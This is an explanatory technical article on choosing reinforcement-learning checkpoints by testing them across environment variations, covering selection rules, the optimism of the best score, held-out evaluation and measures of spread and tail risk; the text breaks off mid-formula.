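# Choosing reinforcement learning policies by testing saved checkpoints in varied environments

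## Policies, checkpoints and environment variations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its settings so that later actions receive higher rewards. Engineers use this method to train game players, robot controllers and language models. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes to what it does next. Each change of settings creates a slightly different policy, so one training run produces a long series of them, and engineers have to decide which to report or deploy. They usually choose the last policy or the one with the highest average score in the training environment. A more demanding method is to run the saved policies in many altered versions of that environment and choose by the whole pattern of scores.

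### Environment, policy and return

*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard formal description of an environment, which has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. For example, in the half-cheetah, a common test task, a simulated two-legged robot with eight rigid links and six motorised joints has to walk along a track. The state is a list of numbers for the position and speed of the robot's body parts. An action is a list of six forces, one for each joint. The transition probabilities come from the physics simulator, which uses the current state and the six forces to compute where the body will be a moment later. The reward at each step grows with forward progress and shrinks with energy use and collisions.

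The agent is whatever does the acting, here the robot's controller. An episode is one attempt, from a starting position to a fall or to a time limit (1,000 steps for the half-cheetah in some versions). Researchers write the policy as π, the state at step *t* as *s* with the index *t*, and the action as *a* with the same index. The return of one episode is then the sum of its rewards, and the expected return of the policy is the average of that sum over all the episodes that could occur:

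$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

*T* is the last step of the episode. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; with γ = 1, the sum is the total reward. 𝔼 is the average over the starting positions and any randomness in the simulator or the policy. Many policies are random because they draw their actions from a probability distribution.

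Nobody can compute this average exactly for even a moderately complex robot. The practical substitute is the mean return over *n* runs of the policy, called rollouts. The mean of a few rollouts is noisy, which leads to wrong choices between policies of similar quality even when the environment doesn't change.

### Why one run leaves many candidates

The policy of a modern system is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical parameters. Training alternates between running the current policy to collect data and using that data to update the parameters. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at one point in training. For example, a run of one million steps that saves a copy every fifty thousand steps produces twenty checkpoints.

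The twentieth checkpoint is often not the best, and Echevarrieta and colleagues trace this to how training works. Each update rests on an estimate from a limited sample of episodes, so a longer stride that worked well in those episodes may tip the robot over in others. The policy also generates its own training data, so a change of gait changes the states the robot passes through, and the next update uses a different kind of data. Training adds random actions to discover better ones, and many algorithms base new estimates of future reward on older estimates, which carries errors forward.

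The effect can be large even for a single update. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) studied policies trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm that restricts how far each update moves the policy). They computed many alternative updates from the same starting parameters, each using a different random batch of data, and measured the return after each one. In Walker2D, another two-legged robot, these returns had a standard deviation of 799 points, averaged over ten training runs. A modified version of PPO reduced this to 196 while reaching comparable returns, so most of the spread was not inherent in the task. For the half-cheetah, the standard deviation with plain PPO was 265, and the modification did not help.

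Published training curves tend to hide this. Researchers usually average the curve over several runs and smooth it over neighbouring evaluations. *For SALE* (2023) points out that the result can look stable even when a single run shows large drops between one evaluation and the next. Echevarrieta and colleagues measured how far the newest policy had declined, on a scale from 0 (the best so far) to 1 (at or below the run's average). The median was 0.02 for a simple lunar-landing task and 0.44 for Walker2d, which means the newest walking policy had typically lost almost half of the distance between the run's average and its best.

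Another difficulty is that two policies can earn the same return and still behave very differently, as Jabs and colleagues also stress. One robot may lift its feet well clear of the ground while another shuffles in a way that happens to work on this particular floor. Both get the same score on the standard track, and extra rollouts in the training environment will not change that.

### The procedure in four steps

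Testing in varied environments is meant to separate such policies. The procedure is as follows.

1. Save checkpoints at regular intervals during training.
2. Choose a set of environment variations, that is, versions of the environment with something changed. The standard version, or nominal environment, normally stays in the set.
3. Run every checkpoint in every variation for a fixed number of rollouts, and enter the scores in a results matrix with one row per variation and one column per checkpoint.
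4. Apply a selection rule, which turns the matrix into the choice of one checkpoint.

The following matrix is invented for illustration. Each cell holds the percentage of rollouts in which the robot walked 20 metres.

| Environment variation | Checkpoint at 1 million steps | Checkpoint at 2 million steps | Checkpoint at 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 84 | 91 | 95 |
| Slippery floor | 70 | 77 | 38 |
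| Heavier torso | 75 | 73 | 86 |
| Weaker motors | 61 | 69 | 57 |
| Tilted starting position | 80 | 82 | 90 |

A selection rule could choose the column with the highest mean, or the column whose lowest score is highest. It could also first require a minimum score in the nominal environment. The right rule depends on what matters to the operator, which can't be read from the matrix. For example, an operator who can pick the robot up after a fall will weigh the slippery-floor scores differently from one who cannot.

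The third step takes the most work. With 100 rollouts per cell, even this small matrix requires 1,500 rollouts. That is usually feasible in simulation, but *RACE* (2026), which deals with robot policies, notes that testing every checkpoint scales poorly with the number of checkpoints and may be unsafe on real hardware. Starting all checkpoints from the same set of initial positions helps, because the comparison then does not depend on which checkpoints got easier starts.

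If the second step compares twenty checkpoints on the same rollouts, the one with the highest score is likely to be both good and lucky, and that score overstates how well it will do next time. *WireCraft* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots that handle cables, kept the three checkpoints per policy that did best on the evaluation rollouts themselves, and it describes its reported figures as optimistic for this reason. The remedy is to hold out some variations from both training and checkpoint selection, and to report the chosen checkpoint's score on those. New rollouts in the old variations would remove the effect of luck, but they would not show whether the choice had been fitted to those particular variations.

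### What can change in an environment

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts variations by the part of the formal environment they affect: the starting state, the transitions (called dynamics in the survey), the observations or the reward. A slightly finer division is useful in practice.

| What changes | Example for the walking robot | Affected part of the environment |
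|---|---|---|
| Starting state | It begins with a tilted torso | Starting distribution |
| Physics | Friction, body mass, motor strength | Transitions |
| Appearance | Different lighting, if the robot has a camera | Observations |
| Layout | Steps or obstacles on the track | Starting state, often also transitions |
| Other agents | A second robot crosses the track | Transitions, from the first robot's point of view |
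| Place of the goal | The finishing point lies to the left | Reward |

Other agents fit this scheme only loosely. Kirk and colleagues concede that they can be treated mathematically as part of the physics, but leave them out of their survey because the methods for dealing with opponents and teammates are quite different. A fixed opponent is a variation like any other, unlike one that learns in response to the policy.

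What researchers test also depends on what is easy to build. Of the 55 test environments in the same survey, 42 vary the state and only 19 vary the physics, because rearranging objects takes less work than writing a simulator with adjustable physical parameters. However, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a software library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, found that changes in physics reduced performance the most in the two control tasks where they compared several sources of change. Delay between a command and its execution, which they count separately, came second for locomotion, where correcting balance too late causes a fall, and reduced the score by about two-thirds.

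The order was reversed for a different sort of robot in the same benchmark, a two-armed one that works from camera images and verbal instructions. It kept 95% of its nominal performance under the largest tested change in gravity, but only 33% under the heaviest image blur. A change in brightness altered the images far more than the blur did, yet barely reduced performance. The size of a change in the input therefore does not reliably predict its effect, and a list of variations copied from one kind of robot may miss the main weakness of another.

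### Inside and outside the training range

How far a variation lies from the training conditions matters as much as its kind. If the half-cheetah trained on floors with friction between 0.5 and 1.1, a floor at 0.7 lies inside the training range even if that exact value never occurred. Researchers call success there interpolation, and success outside the range, such as on a floor at 0.3, extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues add an intermediate case, in which each value occurred in training but never in that combination. For example, a robot that trained with a light torso on slippery floors and a heavy torso on rough ones may fail with a heavy torso on a slippery floor.

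*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) describes an early protocol for testing the distinction. The researchers built three versions of each of six simulated tasks, including the half-cheetah and the one-legged robot Hopper. The first version keeps all physical parameters at their defaults; the half-cheetah's friction, for instance, is 0.8. The second randomizes friction, motor power and torso density for each episode within ranges around their defaults, such as 0.5 to 1.1 for friction. The third uses ranges further from the defaults, such as 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 for friction. The researchers trained policies on each version and tested them on all three, giving nine combinations of training and test versions.

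They counted successes instead of comparing returns. For the walking robots, success meant covering 20 metres. A heavier torso changes how much energy the robot uses and therefore its reward, so returns from different rows of a results matrix may not be comparable at all, whereas the 20-metre criterion is the same in every row.

For plain PPO with a simple network, the success rate averaged over the six tasks was 78% when training and testing both used the default values, and 71% when both used the moderately varied version. The extrapolation score, a geometric mean of three combinations in which testing went beyond training, was 48%. The decline was much steeper on Hopper, where the three figures were 86%, 40% and 10%. Part of this decline is by design, because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default values would struggle in the moderately varied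 version and fail in the third. The drop from 78% to 71% is more informative, because it suggests that ordinary training on varied environments already works fairly well when the test stays within the same range.

Similarly, the study's main finding was that the plain algorithms generalised better overall than two schemes designed for generalisation, which often failed to learn the tasks. The exception was PPO combined with EPOpt, a scheme that concentrates training on the worst-scoring episodes. With the simple network, this combination reached 85% for interpolation and 59% for extrapolation, mostly through gains on tasks with continuous actions, such as walking.

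### Training a robust policy and choosing a finished one

EPOpt and domain randomisation are both training methods. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new physical parameters for each episode so that the policy has to cope with all of them. Another approach adds an adversary, a second learner that pushes the robot where it is weakest. These methods all change the policy's parameters, whereas selection only compares saved checkpoints, so it cannot produce a policy that walks on ice if none of the checkpoints can.

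*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) gives a small example of varying the environment during training. It compares two walking policies, one trained with friction drawn from 0.6 to 1.0 and the other with friction fixed at 1.0. On a real slippery surface, the robot walked more steadily overall with the policy trained with varied friction, though it slipped with both when walking backward. On carpet, the two policies were hard to tell apart.

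Chen and colleagues train each algorithm by its own procedure, then freeze the resulting policy and test it on a common grid of disturbances. The robust methods scored higher than standard ones at every strength of disturbance, by 10.3 points on a normalised scale at the mildest level and 5.1 at the strongest. Both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew, so policies from robust training still need testing. Robust training also still produces a series of checkpoints to choose from, and it changes which rows of the results matrix count as familiar. If the simulator produced a slippery floor during training, that floor can no longer serve as a held-out variation.

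### What counts as brittle behaviour

A low score in a row of the matrix may have several causes, and only some of them are flaws in the policy. Behaviour is brittle if it succeeds in the training conditions but fails after a change that leaves the intended task the same. A gait that collapses when friction falls from 0.8 to 0.7 is clearly brittle. If the motors become too weak to lift the legs, no policy could walk, so the failure gives no information about this one. Other variations fall between these extremes and are merely harder, so even the best policy would lose some points. Some robustness measures therefore use regret, the gap between a policy's score and either the best score attainable in the same variation or the best score any candidate reached there.

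*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) argues that a fair test of generalisation requires a single policy that is optimal in all the training and test tasks. Changing the goal can violate this requirement. If the finishing point moves to the left and the robot cannot observe where it is, no single policy can be right in both versions, and a robot that walks straight on is missing information. If the robot can see the finishing point and still walks steadily straight on, the failure is real. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the robot has kept its skill but applies it to the wrong goal. A score that records only whether the robot arrived cannot distinguish this failure from a fall.

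## Choosing among PPO checkpoints in one unchanged environment

The simplest way to choose a checkpoint is to take the policy with the highest return in the nominal row of the results matrix. Even this is difficult, because the true return of each checkpoint is unknown. Echevarrieta and colleagues studied the problem with PPO. Each PPO update raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. PPO also limits the size of each update, which makes large drops in performance less common but still possible.

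### Three selection rules

Researchers often rely on the software library they train with to choose the policy. Echevarrieta and colleagues found three rules for making this choice across several libraries.

- The last-policy rule returns whatever policy exists when training stops. The library Stable-Baselines3 does this unless the user asks for something else.
- The training-data rule scores each policy by the mean return of the most recent training episodes and keeps the policy with the highest mean. The libraries Sample Factory and RL Games work this way.
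- The validation rule pauses training at intervals, runs the current policy in a few fresh episodes that play no part in training, and keeps the policy with the highest mean return in those.

The training-data rule needs no extra episodes, but the last 50 training episodes come from several successive policies, so their mean describes a mixture of policies. These episodes also contain exploratory random actions and start from different positions. PPO has already used them to update the policy, so whatever worked by chance in them also raises the estimate. Echevarrieta and colleagues found that the training-data estimate usually rose more smoothly than the true return and showed drops late or only weakly. In the lunar-landing and swimming tasks, averaging over more training episodes sometimes made the estimate worse, probably because it brought in older policies.

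### How the study compared them

The researchers trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks: landing a spacecraft, walking on two legs in a simple two-dimensional simulator, and five robot tasks (Swimmer, Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d) in the more demanding simulator MuJoCo. They ran each task with 30 random seeds, which fix the random choices in a run, producing 210 sequences of policies.

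To judge the rules, they needed a close estimate of the true return of every policy in every sequence. They ran all policies in a task from the same 500 starting states and treated each policy's mean return as its true return. The validation rule used different starting states, so a policy that was merely lucky in validation got no credit for that luck in the final comparison.

Validation used only five episodes per policy, and the researchers adjusted the interval between validations to keep the total computation for validation at about 20% of that for learning. A fixed interval would have made the amount hard to predict, since in most of these tasks a poor policy falls early, which makes its episodes short, while a HalfCheetah episode always runs to the time limit.

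Testing each policy for five episodes gave a ranking similar to the one from 500 episodes. Averaged over the 30 runs, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.84 (lunar landing) and 0.98 (Hopper). These figures probably overstate the short test's accuracy somewhat, because a full training run contains everything from helpless to skilled policies, and it is much easier to tell those apart than to order the best few. With a fixed budget, however, more episodes per policy mean fewer policies tested, and Echevarrieta and colleagues found that accuracy fell because good policies appeared and disappeared between two validations.

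To reduce the number of test episodes, the minimum-score rule in *For SALE* stops testing a candidate as soon as it scores lower in an episode than the stored policy did in its worst episode.

### Degradation and selection accuracy

The study's measure of how far the newest policy has declined is called degradation. Write *J* for the true return, π with the index *t* for the policy after update *t*, and π* for the best policy so far. Degradation is then

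$$\delta_t=\frac{J(\pi^*_t)-J(\pi_t)}{J(\pi^*_t)-\min\{J(\pi_t),\ \bar J_t\}}$$

where the barred *J* is the average return of all policies up to that point. The numerator is the loss since the best policy. The denominator is the distance from the best policy down to the average, or down to the newest policy if that is lower still.

Selection accuracy describes the policy that a rule picks, written here with a tilde:

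$$\alpha_t=\frac{J(\tilde\pi_t)-J^{\min}_t}{J(\pi^*_{t+t'})-J^{\min}_t}$$

The lowest return so far counts as 0 and the best return as 1. The extra term *t'* applies only to the validation rule and stands for the additional training that could have been done in the time spent on validation. The validation rule is therefore compared with the best policy of a longer run.

Suppose the best policy so far has a return of 4,000, the average is 2,000, the lowest is 0 and the newest policy has 3,000. Degradation is 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5, which seems serious. But if the last-policy rule picks the newest policy, its accuracy is 3,000 / 4,000 = 0.75, which the study counts as high. Accuracy is more lenient because its scale extends down to the worst policy of the run, which has often learned almost nothing.

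### When the last policy is good enough

Echevarrieta and colleagues split every run into an early phase without steady improvement, a learning phase and a phase in which the return levels off, which gives 21 cases across the seven tasks. Median accuracy was at least 0.75 in 20 cases for the last-policy rule, 20 for the training-data rule and all 21 for the validation rule. The last-policy rule fell short only in the early phase of Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where its median was below 0.25, but few people would deploy a policy from that phase.

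So the simplest rule is often good enough, particularly for tasks such as lunar landing, where the newest policy is nearly always close to the best. The differences between the rules are clearer in direct comparisons, which count how often one rule picked a policy with a higher true return than the other.

| Comparison | Low degradation (below 0.25) | Middle degradation (0.25 to 0.75) | High degradation (above 0.75) |
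|---|---|---|---|
| Validation beats last policy | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Validation beats training data | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| Training data beats last policy | 44% | 61% | 80% |

These percentages exclude ties. Ties made up about 8% of the comparisons involving validation and 31% of those between the other two rules, which often pick the same policy.

The 100% in the top row is close to automatic. High degradation means, by definition, that the newest policy has lost at least three quarters of the distance between the best policy and the average, so a rule that has stored almost any earlier good policy will win. A win also counts the same whether the margin is one point or a thousand. The comparison takes both rules at the same point in training, so unlike the accuracy measure, it does not account for validation's extra computation. The 66% at low degradation is more informative. Even when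 the newest policy was nearly as good as the best, validation with five fresh episodes at intervals selected a better one about two times out of three.

Validation has another small advantage because the researchers chose its number of episodes and cost limit by trying a grid of settings on the same 210 runs and keeping the most accurate. They tuned the training-data rule the same way, but the last-policy rule has no settings to tune. They report that the best settings for individual tasks did little better than the common one, so this advantage is unlikely to explain the large gaps in the table.

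### Why the highest score is too high

Validation finds good policies, but the winning score overstates their return, and a simple model shows by how much. Imagine 20 checkpoints that are all equally good, with a true return of 100. Each receives a score from a handful of episodes, and the standard error (the typical size of the error in such a mean) is 5. Some scores will land near 95, others near 105, and the selection rule takes the highest. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected top score among *K* checkpoints is

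$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{k}\hat J_k\right]=\mu+\sigma\,m_K$$

where μ is the true return, σ the standard error and *m* with the index *K* the average maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 draws this average is about 1.87, so the expected top score is 100 + 5 × 1.87, or about 109. The winner appears to be nine points better than it is, although no individual test was biased. With five checkpoints the expected top score would be about 106, and with 100 checkpoints about 113. Saving checkpoints more often therefore makes the best score look better even if training has not improved at all.

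*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes maximisation bias for researchers who tune an algorithm's settings. This bias means that the expected maximum of several unbiased estimates is at least as large as the maximum of the true values, and usually larger.

In practice checkpoints do differ, so picking the highest score is still worthwhile. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that separates the real gain from the illusory one. Let *h*² be the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. On average, a fraction *h*² of the winner's lead over the mean score is real, and the rest is luck. Suppose the true returns of the 20 checkpoints have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, and each test has a standard error of 5. Then *h*² is 0.5. The winner scores about 113 on average, but its true return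 is about 107. A random pick would average 100 and the best of the 20 about 109, so the rule chooses fairly well, but the winning score overstates the true return by more than six points.

Running more episodes per checkpoint reduces the error only slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. If five episodes give a standard error of 5, 100 episodes give about 1.1, and the expected top score among 20 equally good checkpoints falls from 109 to about 102.

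Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show this effect in *BiGym 2.0*, on a benchmark of household tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. They saved about 20 checkpoints per run, tested each in 100 episodes and compared the best checkpoint's success rate with the mean of the last five. Averaged over nine tasks, the best checkpoint's rate was 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points higher, depending on the training method. In a task where the robot moves a plate between two racks, the choice of measure also changed the ranking of two methods that learn by imitating human demonstrations. ACT scored higher than Diffusion Policy on best checkpoints (70.0% to 67.3%) but lower on the mean of the last five (60.1% to 61.7%).

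Chance could produce gaps of this size. With a true success rate of 60%, 100 episodes give a standard error of about 4.9 points, so the best of 20 equally good checkpoints would score about nine points too high if the errors were independent. The actual effect was probably smaller, because all checkpoints faced the same 100 random seeds and so shared part of their error. Some of the gap also reflects real decline. When a method called DEAS learned to close a dishwasher, its best checkpoints averaged 97.0% and its last five averaged 27.2%, which is far too large a drop to be due to chance.

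Zhang and colleagues report the last-five mean because they could fix that rule in advance. This avoids the bias when the aim is to compare training methods. The mean doesn't help an engineer who has to install one policy on a robot, and for the dishwasher it would hide that a nearly perfect policy existed.

### Separate data for choosing and reporting

The engineer can correct the inflated score by choosing the checkpoint on one set of episodes, discarding its score, and running it again on fresh episodes. In the example with 20 equal checkpoints, the second score averages 100. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes this two-stage method and its limit. If noise in the first stage led the engineer to choose an inferior checkpoint, the second stage gives an unbiased estimate of that checkpoint's performance but does not replace it with a better one.

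The rule also forbids switching checkpoints after seeing the results on the fresh episodes. If the chosen checkpoint does poorly and the engineer then tries the runner-up on the same episodes, those episodes have become selection data and the bias returns. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026), a study of a compressed robot policy, the researchers picked the checkpoint that succeeded in 24 of 36 selection trials and fixed that choice before running any held-out test. On layouts not used in training or selection, it succeeded in 18 of 36 trials, while the checkpoints saved just before and after it succeeded in 20 and 21. The researchers still reported the 18. With only 36 trials each, the three results are practically indistinguishable, so there was no good reason to switch.

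Developers of language models face the same problem when they pick the highest-scoring checkpoint from a training run. In one case from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a checkpoint's score on trivia questions fell from 66.7% on a test of about 36 questions to 55.6% on one of 500. For agents that work in a computer terminal, *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) describes choosing the checkpoint on one set of validation tasks and reporting its score on separate benchmarks.

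The fall from 24 to 18 in the robot study may have a cause besides luck. The selection trials reproduced the layouts from the training data, and the researchers think the policy had partly specialised in those scenes.

The same arithmetic applies to a results matrix with several environment variations. Suppose 20 checkpoints have the same average success rate over all possible variations, but each does better in some than in others, with a standard deviation of 15 points. An engineer tests them in five variations, with enough rollouts to make each measured success rate nearly exact. Each checkpoint's mean over the five still has a standard error of 15 / √5, or 6.7 points, because another five variations would have given a different mean. The checkpoint with the highest mean will then look about 12.5 points better than it is, and additional rollouts in the same five variations will not reduce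 this error. Testing that checkpoint in held-out variations corrects for it, provided they come from the same range of conditions as the first five.

### Longer tests on a real cart-pole

A checkpoint can easily be tested in hundreds of simulated episodes, but on a physical machine its first test may have to be a single episode. Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) worked under this constraint in *NFQ2.0* with a cart-pole, a motor-driven cart on a rail with a pole that hangs from a pivot. The controller has to swing the pole up and then balance it by moving the cart back and forth. They used an updated version of neural fitted Q-iteration, a 2005 method that learns to predict the future penalties from each action, rather than PPO.

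After every training episode, the researchers ran the current policy once for 400 steps, or 20 seconds. Across five training runs, the lowest average cost came from a policy saved after 74 episodes of the fifth run. They then tested this policy and four later ones from the same run five more times each, for up to 4,800 steps (four minutes), from several random starting positions.

| Policy saved after | Steps until the pole stays within 10° of upright | Average deviation while balancing |
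|---|---|---|
| 74 episodes | 75.6 | 1.68° |
| 105 episodes | 844.8 | 1.48° |
| 134 episodes | 71.4 | 1.24° |
| 160 episodes | 91.0 | 1.23° |
| 206 episodes | 77.8 | 1.27° |

Lange and colleagues judged the policy saved after 134 episodes to be the best. It stabilised the pole faster than the original winner by a margin well within the variation between trials, but its balancing was clearly steadier. The policy saved after 105 episodes is the most worrying, because it looked fine in its 20-second test but in several of the longer tests it balanced the pole for a while and then dropped it.

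Part of the original winner's lead was luck. It brought the pole upright in 59 steps in the single test but needed about 70 on average in the longer ones. The scoring also favoured it, because most of the cost in a 20-second episode arises during the swing-up, so a fast start affected the score more than steady balancing afterwards.

The starting positions introduced a different bias. Each test began where the previous training episode had left the cart, after the computer had finished its learning update. These updates took longer as data accumulated, so the pole had more time to stop swinging before the test. Early policies often started with the pole already moving, which probably made the swing-up easier, while policies after about 200 episodes had to start from rest. Some later policies also got high costs because their test happened to start near the end of the rail, and they performed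 normally when the researchers retested them from random positions. Averaging over more tests of this kind would not have removed the drift in starting conditions, so every candidate needs the same set of starts, as Echevarrieta and colleagues used in simulation.

Screening all policies briefly and retesting a few at length is sensible when machine time is limited, although the short test may eliminate the best policy. Reporting the winner's score still requires a fresh test after the second round.

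### What nominal tests leave out

All the PPO and cart-pole tests used the nominal environment. The 500 starting states differ slightly in the body's position and speed, but floor friction, limb mass and motor strength stay the same. High selection accuracy in these studies means that a rule found a policy close to the best of its run under those conditions. The scores don't measure how well the policy would perform if friction, mass or strength changed.

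In the hypothetical matrix for the walking robot, validating only in the nominal environment would select the checkpoint at 3 million steps, which does worst of the three on the slippery floor.

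## Measures of spread and worst cases for policies with similar average returns

An average return leaves out two kinds of variation. A policy's return can vary between rollouts in the same environment, and its typical return can vary between environments. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) studied the first kind in *Beyond Expected Return*. They open with the example of an imaginary robot that cooks breakfast. An erratic policy makes a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, about one day a week. A steady policy makes a slightly plainer breakfast every day. If both have the same expected return, the average gives no reason to prefer either, although most people would probably want the steady one.

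### Spread between rollouts

Returns vary because motors execute commands inexactly, sensors give noisy readings and episodes start from different positions. This variation matters for choosing a policy only if it affects some policies more than others. If a faulty sensor adds random error from the same distribution to every recorded reward, all policies have the same spread and the average is enough to rank them. Starting positions usually affect policies unequally, because one gait can recover from a bad start that makes another gait fall.

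Flageat and colleagues call a policy reproducible if its returns differ little between rollouts. They measure the spread with the MAD:

$$\mathrm{MAD}(\pi)=\operatorname{median}_i\left|R_i-\operatorname{median}_j R_j\right|$$

Here *R* with an index is the return of one rollout. The paper introduces MAD as the mean absolute deviation, but the formula uses medians throughout, so the accurate name is median absolute deviation. For example, five rollouts with returns of 20, 90, 100, 100 and 110 have a median of 100. Their distances from it are 80, 10, 0, 0 and 10, and the median distance is 10. If the worst return were 0 instead of 20, the MAD would still be 10. Flageat and colleagues chose MAD because it is insensitive to outliers, whereas one odd rollout in a small sample can greatly inflate a standard deviation.

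To compare policies, they combine average and spread in a lower confidence bound (LCB):

$$\mathrm{LCB}(\pi)=P_\pi-\alpha\,\sigma_\pi$$

*P* is the mean return, σ is the MAD and α is a weight of zero or more that the user chooses. It is the number of points of average return the user would give up to reduce the spread by one point. Suppose one policy has a mean of 5,000 and a MAD of 100, and another has a mean of 4,800 and a MAD of 20. With α = 0, only the averages count, so the first policy ranks higher. At α = 2.5 both have an LCB of 4,750, and with any larger weight the second, steadier policy ranks higher.

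Training does not use the weight, so the user can set it after the rollouts. However, an engineer who tries several weights after seeing the scores can choose one that favours the policy they already prefer. It is safer to decide before seeing the scores how much average return to give up for a steadier policy.

### Four algorithms on two simulated robots

Flageat and colleagues trained policies for Ant and HalfCheetah in the simulator Brax using four algorithms. SAC and TD3 learn to predict the future reward of each action and shift the policy towards actions with high predicted reward. Evolution strategies (ES) make many randomly altered copies of a policy and move its parameters towards the copies that scored best. Their own algorithm, R-ES, is a version of ES that optimises for high average return and low spread together.

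Ten policies per algorithm were trained under each of five noise conditions, and every final policy was run 256 times under the noise it had trained with. The table shows results for Ant under two of these conditions. The standard deviations are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's scores for a version of LCB that uses the standard deviation.

| Algorithm | Random starts: mean | MAD | Standard deviation | Noisy actions: mean | MAD | Standard deviation |
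|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 1.70 | 773 | 6,752 | 119.22 | 1,614 |
| TD3 | 4,796 | 0.74 | 799 | 5,003 | 107.94 | 741 |
| ES | 5,306 | 0.31 | 52 | 4,349 | 0.87 | 181 |
| R-ES | 5,156 | 0.11 | 20 | 4,790 | 0.55 | 58 |

With noisy actions, TD3's average return is less than 5% higher than that of R-ES, but the MAD of the TD3 policies is almost 200 times larger.

SAC has the highest average return in both conditions, so whether it is the best choice depends on α, the weight given to spread. With random starts and α = 2,000, its LCB falls to 3,646, below R-ES at 4,865 and ES at 4,627. The ranking changes at an α of roughly 1,300. The weight has to be this large because the MADs are tiny compared with the returns. Flageat and colleagues suggest rescaling both quantities to the same range, so that α trades a percentage of performance for a percentage of reproducibility.

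They also conclude that ES and R-ES produce more reproducible policies under every kind of noise. This is true for Ant, but the results for HalfCheetah are mixed. With random starts on HalfCheetah, ES had a MAD of 154, compared with 151 for SAC and 100 for both TD3 and R-ES. The researchers think ES favours steady policies because it optimises the average return of many altered copies of a policy, which steers it away from policies that score higher but do badly when slightly altered.

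Low spread has no value by itself. When the researchers added noise to the parameters of the Ant policies, the R-ES policies were perfectly reproducible, with a MAD of 0.00, but had learned practically nothing, with an average return of 6.

The same method can measure how consistently a robot moves. Flageat and colleagues recorded how long each foot touched the ground, calculated the distance between every pair of rollouts and took the MAD of those distances. ES policies were much less consistent by this measure on HalfCheetah than on Ant. Even if a robot's returns are steady, consistent movement matters where people work near it and learn to expect certain movements.

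### Rare failures and the worst outcomes

The MAD can miss occasional failures, which is a serious weakness when choosing a policy to deploy. If a superb breakfast scores 100, burnt eggs score 0 and the steady policy's breakfast scores 85, both policies average 85. The erratic policy scores 100 on 85% of its breakfasts, so its median is 100 and its MAD is 0. The steady policy's MAD is also 0, so the LCB rates the two as equal for every weight. The standard deviation does separate them, at about 36 for the erratic policy and 0 for the steady one.

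The Ant results suggest that this happens in practice. For normally distributed returns, the standard deviation is about 1.5 times the MAD. For the SAC policies with random starts it is more than 400 times the MAD, and for TD3 more than 1,000 times. The means are also below the medians, by about 170 points for SAC and 260 for TD3. This is probably because most rollouts of these policies are nearly identical and a few have much lower returns.

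Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, dealt with this problem by measuring spread and risk separately. For spread they use the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which they consider better than the MAD for lopsided distributions. It would still be 0 for the erratic cook, because the burnt eggs all fall below the 25th percentile. For risk they use the conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

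$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(R)=\mathbb{E}\left[R\mid R\le \mathrm{VaR}_q(R)\right]$$

The value at risk (VaR) is the return below which a fraction *q* of the rollouts fall, and CVaR is the average return of those rollouts. This definition of CVaR holds for continuous distributions; for a finite list of scores, CVaR is the average of the lowest fraction *q*. The erratic cook's worst 20% of breakfasts are the 15% with burnt eggs plus another 5% that are superb, so the CVaR is 25, compared with 85 for the steady cook. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) notes that CVaR equals the ordinary mean at *q* = 1 and the worst possible outcome at *q* = 0.

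Chan and colleagues took the last checkpoint from each of 30 training runs per algorithm on simulated robot tasks and ran it 30 times. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training, but their final policies did relatively poorly on both spread and risk. This agrees with the Ant results, which is reassuring because the study used a different simulator and divided both measures by each policy's median return.

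More recent work applies these measures in other fields. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) calculates the CVaR over repeated rollouts of each trained policy for defending computer networks. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of epidemic control, ranks algorithms by combining measures of spread and risk with task-specific ones. The best algorithm was the same with and without the general reliability measures. However, the study's risk scores describe drops in performance during training, so they help an engineer choose an algorithm but not which of its checkpoints to keep.

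Average return and CVaR can also favour different actions in the same situation. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) tests planning methods on five tasks built to produce this conflict. In one, a short path through a maze carries a high risk of a severe penalty from a guard, while a longer path is safe.

### Spread between environments

All these measures describe rollouts under one set of conditions. Flageat and colleagues tested each policy only with the kind of noise it had trained with, so their results do not show how a policy trained with random starts would perform with noisy actions. Finding that out requires testing every policy under every condition, as in a results matrix.

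An engineer who pools the rollouts from all environments mixes the two kinds of variation. If every environment has the same number of rollouts, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sigma_e^2+\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2$$

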